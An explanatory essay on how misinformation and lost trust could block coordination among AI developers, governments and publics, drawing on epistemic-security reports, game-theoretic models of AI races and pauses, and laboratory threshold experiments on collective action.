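# How epistemic harms undermine coordination on AI safety and governance

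## What is the argument that epistemic harms block action on AI?

Epistemic harm is damage to people's ability, alone or together, to form accurate beliefs and to know whom to trust. Since about 2020, a small group of researchers has argued that this damage makes societies worse at handling emergencies, because people who disagree about what is happening struggle to respond together. Writers on AI risk have applied the same argument to AI. If AI is dangerous, companies, governments and voters will have to agree on precautions, which is hard while they disagree about whether the danger exists, how large it is and whose evidence to believe.

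The simplest epistemic harm is false belief. Elizabeth Seger, a policy researcher at the British think tank Demos who has written or led much of the work on the subject, gives a recent example in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026). After an attack in the English town of Southport in July 2024, officials were slow to report what had happened. Meanwhile, invented stories about the attacker's identity spread on social media, and a summer of unrest followed, with incitement against Muslims and migrants.

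Lost trust in reliable sources does damage even when nobody believes a falsehood. People who stop listening to health officials ignore their good advice along with the bad. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, think this probably explains the reluctance over vaccines and masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. People can also distrust evidence. Seger mentions in *Exploring epistemic security*, an article of December 2022, that claims about a faked video were used to justify a coup in Gabon. When the evidence is genuine, a liar who can dismiss it as fake gains an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend.

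People can also be unsure what others believe. In 2019, rumours spread on WhatsApp that Metro Bank was in trouble, and customers withdrew their money although the bank was solvent. Some presumably believed the rumour. But even a customer who knew it was false had a reason to withdraw her money if she expected enough others to believe it, because no bank can pay everyone at once.

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes that produce, spread and assess reliable information. In the 2022 article, Seger summarises it as "keeping knowledge safe", by analogy with national security. The Global Forum for Media Development, a network that supports journalism, reserves "information integrity" for the quality of content. Its *Epistemic security* uses the broader term for whether the whole system by which a society comes to know things stays trustworthy.

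### Acting together

In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if everyone acted, but each is tempted to leave it to the others or afraid of acting alone. For example, the households on a private road full of potholes would all rather pay their share of a new surface than keep driving on the old one. But each would prefer that the others pay for it, and each worries about paying when the others don't.

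Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, distinguish the temptation not to cooperate from the fear that others won't. Temptation is the obstacle in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Suppose the owners of two cafés on one street would both like Sundays off. Each still does better by opening: if the other café closes, hers can have all the Sunday trade, and if the other opens, she avoids losing customers to it. So both open and split the trade, and neither owner gets the day off. Fear is the obstacle in the coordination game, in which each player wants to cooperate if, and only if, she expects the others to. For example, two people moving a sofa are each happy to lift if the other does, but neither wants to lift alone.

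People's expectations of each other depend on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose the host of a picnic moves it to a different park and emails the guests in blind copy. Every guest now knows the new place, but none of them can tell whether the others have heard, and a cautious guest may well go to the old park to look for them. If the host had sent the same news with the addresses visible, the guests would not have had that worry.

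Facts matter more to some of these people than to others. The café owners fully understand their position and open anyway, so telling them more would change little. Whether the sofa movers and the picnic guests succeed depends on what they believe about one another. How much epistemic harm matters for AI therefore depends partly on which game the parties are in, and they may also disagree about which game that is.

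Four groups would have to coordinate on AI. Developers build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Legislatures can bind the developers in their own countries. States, above all the United States and China, would have to restrain themselves and each other. Publics determine what their politicians can do without losing support. These groups would have to coordinate on safety standards (the precautions a developer must take), testing (who examines a model, and which results stop its release) and pacing, among other things. Pacing, a proposal under open discussion in 2026, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Agreements between rivals also need verification, an agreed way to check that the parties keep their word.

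Each of these involves factual judgements. Two developers cannot settle on a test that should halt a release unless they roughly agree on what a dangerous result looks like. A government that doubts the danger will think a pacing agreement gives its rivals an advantage.

### From pandemics to AI

The general form of the argument goes back to *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, October 2020), a report that brought together work by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER), the Alan Turing Institute and the British defence ministry's science laboratory. Its leading examples of danger were pandemics and climate change. The researchers' central claim, stated in CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, is that collective action becomes less likely when a community lacks a shared belief about the nature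 of a crisis or about whether a proposed response would work. Later versions of the argument often make stronger claims.

The 2020 report traces the problem to several changes in how people get information. Hostile actors and people who are simply mistaken can spread falsehoods more easily than before. Abundant information spreads attention thin, so publishers trade off accuracy against attracting readers. Insular groups form online and reject whatever challenges them. Software that selects or writes what people read also makes it harder to judge any single source. The report treats AI as one of the causes, through recommendation algorithms and language processing systems, and leaves the question of agreement on what to do about AI for later.

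Seger's 2022 article describes how epistemic harms impede collective action. People who receive conflicting information tend to reach conflicting conclusions, even if each of them reasons well. When they stop trusting experts and authorities, a society also loses the channels it would use to organise a response, and distrust of outsiders hampers cooperation within and between countries. A society may also fail to notice a threat in the first place, because the people responsible for spotting new threats may miss one in a noisy information environment, or an adversary may deliberately distract them.

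By then, researchers on catastrophic AI risk had begun to list this damage among AI's possible effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, name "eroded epistemics" as one of eight speculative hazards that contribute to existential risk, meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They mean that a flood of misinformation or highly persuasive AI systems could make people less rational. Clarke and Whittlestone connect the damage to cooperation more directly. They describe a world in which society splits into communities with separate beliefs as many groups use AI to promote different ideas, and even honest sources lose credibility because everybody knows how easy fabrication has become. They argue that declining trust in sources that several political camps accept could then hamper attempts at cooperation.

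In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use the strongest wording, writing that sustained AI-powered disinformation could "fracture shared reality and make collective decision-making impossible". But they also treat coordination failure as a separate amplifier of risk, one that can prevent collective action even when everyone agrees on the problem. On that view, repairing a society's shared knowledge would remove one obstacle to collective action but not the others.

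These works mostly describe AI damaging a society's response to some other crisis, and Clarke and Whittlestone's worked example is another pandemic. The claim that epistemic harm blocks action on AI goes further, because it treats AI as both the danger that calls for agreement and a cause of the failure to agree. This is a natural extension, but pandemics are a loose precedent for it. Everyone can see the people a pandemic makes sick, while the worst AI risks lie in the future and much of the evidence about them comes from specialised tests.

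### A rising threshold

Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), argues that epistemic security is a concern because the level a society needs is rising. Seger grants that the present state of epistemic security may not be especially dire, and that the threats to it may not grow much. This argument therefore doesn't depend on showing that people are becoming less able to tell what is true, which is hard to establish.

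Let *E* be a society's epistemic security and *T* the threshold it must meet to prepare for and respond to the crises it faces. The society is in trouble when *E* < *T*. This can happen because *E* falls, but it can also happen while *E* stays flat or improves, if *T* rises faster.

*T* might rise if dangers develop faster, because there may be only months to settle a scientific dispute instead of decades. It might also rise if any of several actors could unleash a danger, because preventing it would require agreement among all of them rather than only within one town.

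Seger's version has the advantage that it could hold even if misinformation is no worse than it was twenty years ago, but it is hard to test. Neither *E* nor *T* has an agreed unit, and whenever a society fails to act, someone can say afterwards that the threshold must have been higher than its epistemic security. Seger's version also differs from what campaigners now say. Demos, where Seger works, published a paper on the subject in February 2025 and followed it in August 2026 with *Epistemic Security* (2026), which opens by stating that Britain's information environment is becoming more vulnerable. That claim is about *E*, so it needs evidence of actual decline.

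### The four crises of the 2026 report

The fullest recent exercise in this line of work is Seger's *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026), which Demos published in January with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. In September 2025 the two organisations convened 30 experts from industry, academia and government to develop four crisis scenarios. In one, a bank run brings down the British financial system. In another, deepfakes and coordinated disinformation blame a minority community for a far-right chemical attack, and violence against that community follows. In a third, a legal system breaks down because AI has corrupted digital records and nobody can verify evidence. In the fourth, a foreign technology power uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

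The participants used a method from national security work. For each crisis, they mapped the actors (citizens, attackers, governments, platforms, service providers) and the technological, social and political forces acting on them. They also used red-teaming, working through a situation from the adversary's side. Then they added possible remedies to the maps to see where each would interrupt the crisis. Seven areas for action came up in all four cases, including local news, media literacy, proof of where content comes from, crisis rules for online platforms and the management of AI risk.

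In the banking scenario, hostile states spend months wearing down confidence in British banks with exaggerated but half-true stories. Small, real thefts from accounts come to light, and propagandists present them as proof of a cover-up. Panic spreads through social media and faked videos of trusted financial figures. Withdrawals overload the banks' computer systems. One bank then asks the Treasury for emergency help, which everyone takes as confirmation of collapse.

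Seger stresses that each link has a precedent, such as the Metro Bank rumours. The precedents show that the scenario is possible, but they are very little evidence of how often such things happen. If, for illustration, each of the five links had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would happen on average once in 32 tries, even though no single link looks far-fetched. Experts writing a crisis scenario will also choose links that lead to a crisis and leave out the many occasions when a rumour fizzled or a regulator calmed people down. Seger writes that the crash has not happened yet only because the right factors have not aligned, but one could say the same of any disaster that has never occurred.

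The researchers claim a track record. According to the newsletter distillations/constellations' *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), the report refers to scenario work from 2018 in which participants imagined a global pandemic with speculation about its origin, a lot of disinformation and an added burden on health services. That prediction deserves some credit, but a fair assessment would also count the misses. The six scenarios behind the 2020 report also included ethnic cleansing and a general loss of the ability to tell truth from fiction, and Britain has seen neither. Such scenarios are best read as a way to find weak points, which is mainly how their makers use them.

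None of the four crises of 2026 is a failure to agree on the governance of AI, and the British government has not yet acted on that problem either. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a National Centre for Information Defence to detect, attribute and disrupt disinformation from hostile states (Martin, 2026, *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*). This is only a small part of what Seger and colleagues mean by epistemic security.

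### The argument in four premises

Assembled from these works and applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. People act together against a danger only if they share some facts about it.
2. Disputes over evidence have blocked or delayed such action before.
3. The people who would have to agree on AI lack the shared facts they need.
4. AI itself widens the gap between them.

The conclusion is that epistemic harm makes coordinated action on AI less likely, and increasingly so the longer the parties wait.

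Premise 1 requires states and companies to agree on only some facts before they sign anything. The 2020 work suggests that the most important are the nature of the danger and whether the proposed response would work. The coordination game adds a third, that the others accept these facts too. The premise makes shared facts a necessary condition for coordination, not a sufficient one, since the café owners share every relevant fact and still open on Sundays.

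Premise 2 is a claim about history. Governments have often delayed while experts disagreed, but that doesn't show that the disagreement caused the delay. In some of these disputes, people who would lose from action on a finding deliberately spread doubt about it, a tactic known as manufactured doubt. If those people had the power to block action anyway, the dispute may have been an excuse for the deadlock rather than the cause.

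The epistemic security literature is least useful for assessing premise 3. Its cases are pandemics, riots and bank runs, where the public has to respond within days or weeks. Bargaining over AI involves far fewer people, who are well informed, and some of them hold evidence that the rest have never seen. Seger cites a survey finding that only 43% of Britons consider their government trustworthy, but surveys of general trust don't measure whether two AI companies or two governments can agree on what a test result means.

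Premise 4 makes the problem urgent. Without it, the first three premises still imply a deadlock, but one that time and better research might ease. AI risk writers are also most openly ambivalent about this premise. Clarke and Whittlestone, who warn of splintered communities and persuasion tools, also expect that machine translation could help people in different countries find common ground, and that AI-based monitoring could let laboratories prove to one another that they are controlling dangerous research.

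## Why would disagreement about a danger stop people from avoiding it together?

Suppose the heads of two AI developers must each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, she gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both race, they get 2 each. But if either races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that leaves both with 0.

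Once anyone races, then, a player keeps her payoff only with probability 1 − *p*. Her expected payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| She pauses | 3 | 1 × (1 − *p*) |
| She races | 5 × (1 − *p*) | 2 × (1 − *p*) |

If the rival races, racing gives her twice the payoff of pausing at any *p* below 1. Pausing alone wouldn't make her safer, because the rival's racing is enough to cause the disaster. If the rival pauses, pausing gives her 3 and racing gives her 5 × (1 − *p*), so pausing is her best reply only if *p* is at least 0.4.

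When *p* is below 0.4, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the café owners who both open on Sundays. Above 0.4, they are in a coordination game, like the two people moving a sofa. Game theorists call this kind a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each player acts on her own estimate of *p*, so two people in the same situation can believe they are in different games. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) points out that a prisoner's dilemma involves fear as well as temptation. Believing that the danger is large therefore removes the temptation but not the fear of what the other player will do.

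The crossover at 0.4 depends on what the players stand to win and lose. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives a general formula. If winning alone is better than a mutual pause by *W*, and disaster is worse than a mutual pause by *D*, the game changes at *p* = *W* / (*W* + *D*). Here *W* is 2 and *D* is 3, which gives 0.4. The crossover falls to 10% for someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. So two people who agree on the probability can still see different games because they weigh the outcomes differently, and better evidence about *p* won't resolve that difference.

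This explains some of the dispute over which game AI development is. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that it is a prisoner's dilemma if racing is the better choice whatever the others do. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), model it as a trust dilemma, and give the example of a state that believes there is a 10% chance that superintelligence escapes control and threatens human survival. These positions are compatible because they assume different payoffs.

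### Two ways to fail

Suppose one player believes *p* is 0.5 and the other believes it is 0.1. If the worried player pauses, the sceptic expects 4.5 from racing and 3 from pausing. If she races, he expects 1.8 from racing and 0.9 from pausing. He therefore races whatever she does. If she knows this, she expects 1 from racing and 0.5 from pausing, so she races too. By her estimate, each of them gets 1, when both could have had 3 by pausing.

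But the sceptic loses as well. Even at *p* = 0.1, he values a mutual pause at 3 and a mutual race at 1.8, so he would sign a pause that somebody could enforce. The disagreement prevents a pause only because nobody can enforce one. This qualifies the claim that people must agree on the facts before they can act together, but it depends on the payoffs. If a mutual pause were worth 1.5 to each player, anyone who put *p* below 0.25 would prefer the race and refuse to sign. People who expect large benefits from AI soon and see little danger in it presumably think the payoffs are closer to that.

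Suppose both players put the danger at 0.5, but each thinks the other puts it at 0.1. Each expects the other to race, so both race. They agree about the danger, and the failure comes from their higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. Experience won't correct the mistake, because a worried player who expects her rival to race acts just as a sceptic would. Each can therefore take the other's racing as proof that the other is a sceptic.

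Talking may not help rivals coordinate much. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), recounts an exchange at a World Economic Forum meeting in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. In the worked game, though, a sceptic who means to race gets 4.5 if his rival pauses and 1.8 if she doesn't, so he would gain by persuading her that he is willing to pause. Sincere players would make the same statement, so a rival learns little from hearing it.

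A player can also be wrong about what the other thinks she believes. Both players may believe that *p* = 0.5 and know that the other does too, while one of them suspects that the other still thinks she is a sceptic. She then expects him to race in self-defence, so she races too. Common knowledge of the danger rules out every mistake of this kind, but it doesn't guarantee a pause, because at *p* = 0.5 a player who expects the other to race for any reason does best to race as well.

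### How much trust a pause needs

Let *q* be the probability that the rival pauses. At *p* = 0.5, pausing is worth 3*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), and racing is worth 2.5*q* + 1(1 − *q*). Pausing is at least as good only if *q* is at least 0.5. At other values of *p*, the same calculation gives:

| Probability of disaster she believes in | How likely the rival must be to pause |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | No probability is enough |
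| 0.4 | 100% |
| 0.45 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 9% |

Small doubts about a rival compound. If a player thinks it 60% likely that her rival shares her 0.5 estimate of the danger, and 80% likely that he would pause if he did, she puts the chance that he pauses at 48%. That is too low for her to pause, so she races. A rival who can follow her reasoning will race too.

The penalty for falling behind affects how sure a player must be that her rival will pause, but not the crossover. If a player who paused alone got 0 instead of 1, the game would still change at *p* = 0.4, but at *p* = 0.5 she would need to be 67% sure that her rival would pause. On these assumptions, fear of losing to China, for example, can't turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make it much harder for the players to coordinate on a pause.

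Pausing together is easier if one player can pause first, irrevocably and in full view. At *p* = 0.5, a rival who shares her estimate will follow, since he then gets 3 by pausing and 2.5 by racing. If she races, he will race too, and she gets 1. If she pauses, she gets 3 if he shares her estimate and 0.5 if he is a sceptic, so she should pause as long as she thinks it at least 20% likely that he shares it. She still has to judge what he believes, but she can be much less confident that he agrees with her than if she could not visibly pause first.

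Fudenberg and Koh study similar doubts in *Racing to Ruin*, where two firms each advance a dangerous technology until they stop for good. Neither firm knows whether its rival is rational or a "crazy type" that never stops. They focus on a case where the risk is high enough that each rational firm would like to stop if the other does. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium (a set of strategies where no player gains by changing only its own). At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria. At high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

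The firms in this model agree about the risk. But a firm that doubted the danger and would race regardless would look to its rival just like one that never stops, so it is reasonable to infer that doubts about a rival's beliefs would have much the same effect as doubts about whether it will stop. Transparency does not always help in the model. When trust is intermediate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

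### Races between states

Most formal models of a race between states compare the prize for winning with the danger of racing, as the worked game does. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that restraint becomes more stable once the perceived cost of accelerating exceeds the advantage of being first. They assume that both countries have the same information and perceptions, so their model can't show the effect of disagreement. They still conclude that countries will have reason to accelerate until they can build coordination on common knowledge of the global risks.

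Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider an agreement already in force. Keeping it is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth *U*, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. The agreement holds as long as *U* × (1 − *P*) × *w* is below 1, where *P* is the probability of catastrophe in an unrestrained race and *w* is the chance that the first side to cheat wins. With *U* at 1.5 and *P* at 0.1, it holds while *w* is below 0.74.

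If inspectors catch cheating early, *w* stays near 0.5. At *U* = 1.5, the agreement then holds even for a state that believes *P* is zero, because cheating is worth only 0.75. Good verification can therefore partly replace a shared estimate of the danger. But this result depends on *U*. A state that values victory at 3 and sees a 10% risk would cheat even with *w* at 0.5. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat by a rival as no better than extinction is a strong simplification.

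*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap in capability between a frontrunner and a laggard. Depending on the size of the gap, the prize and the harm from losing control, both states pause, both race, or both would pause if they trusted each other. The states can also agree about the danger and still act differently, with the frontrunner pausing out of fear and the laggard racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the harm they perceive, even if the real harm is different.

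*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, a leader who deploys first and a follower who doesn't both suffer the whole loss if the system proves uncontrollable. Because a player faces the same loss whether it leads or follows, making that loss larger deters nobody. The same logic applies in the right-hand column of the worked game, where the rival is already racing and *p* shrinks both of a player's payoffs in the same proportion, so it never changes which is larger. Tan presents the result as a description of a race already under way, while RAND's model covers the choice of whether to start one. If Tan is right about where the United States and China now stand, persuading both that AI is dangerous would not be enough to stop them.

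The one disagreement that does matter in Tan's model is over whose AI would be safer. Suppose each side thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. If each counts a disaster as a loss of 100, going first seems to cut the expected loss from 20 to 10, which gives it another reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive a saviour premium. Both sides can feel it at once, although they can't both be right, and it grows with the size of the disaster they fear. So two developers who completely agree that AI is dangerous may race harder because they believe it is.

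The number of competitors and their resources also matter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, firms race above a critical market size, even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human cognitive work) has negative expected value. Splitting the same total resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed.

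### A safety threshold that moves

After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government to make them. In its model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, so racing firms outrun it and pausing firms let it catch up.

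There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment, at a rate that may rise as the gap between that firm and the threshold widens. Each firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. In the simplest form of pacing, both firms move along the threshold at speed *g* and run no risk.

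Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing from the threshold in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant disaster rate that would make racing worth as much as it actually is. They then find three regions:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
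| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The cutoffs measure the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms pace instead of racing, each loses growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and they prefer to race when the hazard is smaller than that. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses more, (1 − *g*)*α*. When the hazard exceeds this larger loss, a leader gains by slowing down alone for a while. In this model the danger depends on the most capable firm, so a leader that slows down makes both firms safer until its rival catches up. This can't happen in the worked game, where one racer creates the whole danger.

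In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, so both firms would prefer pacing. Yet a firm with a small lead races if its rival always races, because racing straight away earns it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits, slightly more than the 0.3396 it would get by slowing down until the rival catches up. Faster safety research would help, because racing would then offer less extra growth. At *g* = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

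The prisoner's dilemma has largely disappeared from this model. Whenever both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, they can sustain pacing, because each sees at once if the other speeds up and can race in reply. Hidden capabilities remove that protection. In an extension, a firm's new capability brings profits and risk, and becomes visible to its rival, only after a fixed deployment lag. A firm can therefore race in secret for the length of the lag and keep the lead it builds. (AI companies do use models internally before they release them.)

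In the low region, pacing fails however short the lag is, and in the high region it can survive any lag. In between, if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. With the same profit rates, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum of about 0.61 units of time, which falls to about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. A pacing arrangement can therefore tolerate less secrecy when the race is less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the firms could shorten the lag by reporting on models before deployment.

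Both firms in this model know the hazard and agree on it, so what follows about disagreement is an inference. Suppose one firm believed the hazard was 0.9 and the other believed it was 0.3. The second firm's estimate would put it in the racing region, so it would race. If the first firm understood this, it would race too, because a hazard of 0.9 isn't high enough to make slowing down worthwhile against a rival that always races. This is the same outcome as in the first failure of the worked game. If the estimates were instead 0.9 and 0.6, both firms would be willing to pace, but the less worried one would be tempted to cheat at any lag longer than 0.09. The pair would then need far more transparency than the more worried firm's estimate alone would require. The firms also count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if they cared about the harm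 to everyone else.

### Agreeing without a shared estimate

Some uncertainty makes agreement easier. People who don't know whether a rule will favour them have a reason to choose one that is good for everybody, which political economists call the veil of uncertainty. Suppose that both players put *p* at 0.1 and that, when both race, the winner gets 4 and the loser 0, which keeps the average at 2, as in the original game. A player who is sure of winning expects 3.6 from the race and will refuse a binding pause worth 3. If the players are equally likely to win, each expects 1.8 and both will sign.

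Roussel and colleagues find a related effect in their model, where moderate uncertainty about whether either side can win the sprint makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions, while confidence encourages racing. They also cite an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion that visible capabilities help, but a firm can use the same information to check whether its rival is cheating or to learn that it is ahead of that rival. A test that revealed both might make an existing agreement safer but a new one harder to reach.

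The veil of uncertainty is a good objection to the idea that more shared knowledge always helps cooperation, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that disagreement about the danger hurts it. If a player thinks *p* is nearly zero and prefers racing to pausing, not knowing who will win gives her no reason to stop.

Differing beliefs can even help people strike a bargain, if its terms depend on the event they disagree about. Suppose the worried player thinks a certain safety test has a 50% chance of exposing dangerous behaviour within a year, and the sceptic thinks the chance is 10%. He promises to make a concession if the test does expose it, which would lose him 10 and gain her 10. His expected loss is 1 by his estimate, and her expected gain is 5 by hers. She can offer him something worth 3 today in return, and both think they have gained. If they had agreed about the test, his expected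 loss would have equalled her expected gain, so no such trade could have left both expecting to gain.

Aarne and Petrie describe a technical form of such a bargain. States could fit AI chips with a processor that enforces agreed rules, start with permissive rules, and add restrictions if new evidence confirms a particular risk. After a major incident, they might instead start with strict rules and relax them as they learn which uses are safe.

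A conditional bargain needs less agreement than a pause. The players can differ about *p*, but they must agree on which test counts, and later on whether the model has failed it. The test must also reveal the danger before the disaster happens, and a worried player may doubt that it will. Tan doubts that even a disaster short of human extinction would slow the race, because the prize for winning would remain. The sceptic must also keep his promise to pause if the model fails the test. If the result persuades him that *p* is above 0.4, he has his own reason to pause when his rival does. If he explains the result away, he still puts *p* at 0.1, and only enforcement will make him pause.

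## What happens in experiments when the danger point is uncertain?

Players in game theory always calculate their best replies, but real people may not, so economists run experiments in which they put students in small groups and give them real money. Everyone in a group loses a large sum unless the group pays enough into a common fund. The required amount, or threshold, stands for the precautions needed to avoid a disaster. Players may not know how bad the disaster would be (impact uncertainty) or how much they must pay to avoid it (threshold uncertainty).

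Groups can fail even when they know the threshold. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original version of the game, in which six people with €40 each had ten rounds to collect €120. If they fell short, they faced a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing whatever they had left. Even at 90%, only about half of the groups succeeded. But the players could not announce their plans, as players can in most later experiments.

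### Poker chips and a spinning wheel

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for a joint project. She could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned €0.05 for each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. (Each player also had €20 in reserve, so nobody went home out of pocket.)

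If everyone contributes 15 chips, each player ends up with €12.50 on top of the reserve. If nobody contributes, each loses €4. This is a coordination game, because a player who expects the others to contribute 15 chips should do the same. Withholding hers would save her €6 but cost her €15.

Ten groups played by these rules. For another ten, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. For ten more, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and the last ten faced both kinds of uncertainty. After the players had contributed, a computerised wheel set the unknown values in front of them. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged her own contribution, but neither was binding.

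| What was uncertain | Mean proposed total | Mean total contributed | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Only four of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold contributed more than 100 chips, and those four still faced at least an 80% chance of disaster.

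The players' incentives explain the collapse. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who contributes it. Every chip also earns her €0.05, so she gets back €0.20 for a chip that may cost her €1, while the group gets back €2. All ten players would therefore gain if everyone contributed everything, but each does better by keeping her expensive chips. Uncertainty about the threshold has turned the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

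Pledges were also less reliable when only the threshold was uncertain. Players pledged about 16 chips each but contributed about eight, and 82% gave less than they had pledged. When nothing was uncertain, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged. In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had faced an uncertain threshold often said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Some had proposed less than the 200 chips that would have guaranteed safety because they thought a lower figure was more believable.

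Still, the players contributed more than zero, the amount pure self-interest predicts. When only the threshold was uncertain, 36% of them contributed exactly ten chips, which was all of the low-priced chips and none of the high-priced ones.

### How much must the uncertainty shrink?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran the game with 300 more students and narrower ranges. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, each chip in the range cuts the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. That is worth €1.50 to the contributor, so she has a reason to pay €1 for the chip. If the range is 140 to 160, a chip cuts the chance by only five points, and she gets back €0.80. A chip in the range is worth buying only if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips, which is the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive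 chip, or 15 / (1 − 0.05).

| Threshold | Mean total contributed | Players who kept their pledges | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

The first and last rows reuse the results from 2012. When the threshold was between 145 and 155 chips, the six groups that weren't certain to escape had a 30% to 80% chance of doing so. When it was between 140 and 160, no group reached even 140 chips. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half but saved no group, while narrowing it from 20 to ten greatly improved groups' chances of escape. Since climate science may never locate a threshold that precisely, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the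 ozone treaty.

But the dividing line depends on the stakes. By the same formula, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would put the line at 100 chips, so players would have a reason to contribute in full even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. McBride (2003) reached a related result for a large class of games: more uncertainty about the threshold lowers contributions when the value at stake is low and raises them when it is high. McBride's own experiment supported this only moderately. If the theory is right, uncertainty about the danger point is a bigger obstacle for people who think the loss from an AI disaster would be moderate than for those who think it would be vastly worse than the cost of precautions.

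### When nobody knows the odds

Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) also tested players who didn't know the odds. In theMain experiment, 180 students played a ten-round game in groups of six, each starting with €40. If a group's contributions fell short of the threshold, it lost 90% of its remaining money. In one version, the threshold was €120. In another, it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240. In the third, a student in another room set the odds by filling in a grid without knowing its purpose, and even the experimenters didn't know them.

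All ten groups reached €120 when they knew that it was the threshold, and the average contribution was €121. Two groups reached it when they knew only the odds, with an average of €101. None reached it when they didn't know the odds, and the average was €83.

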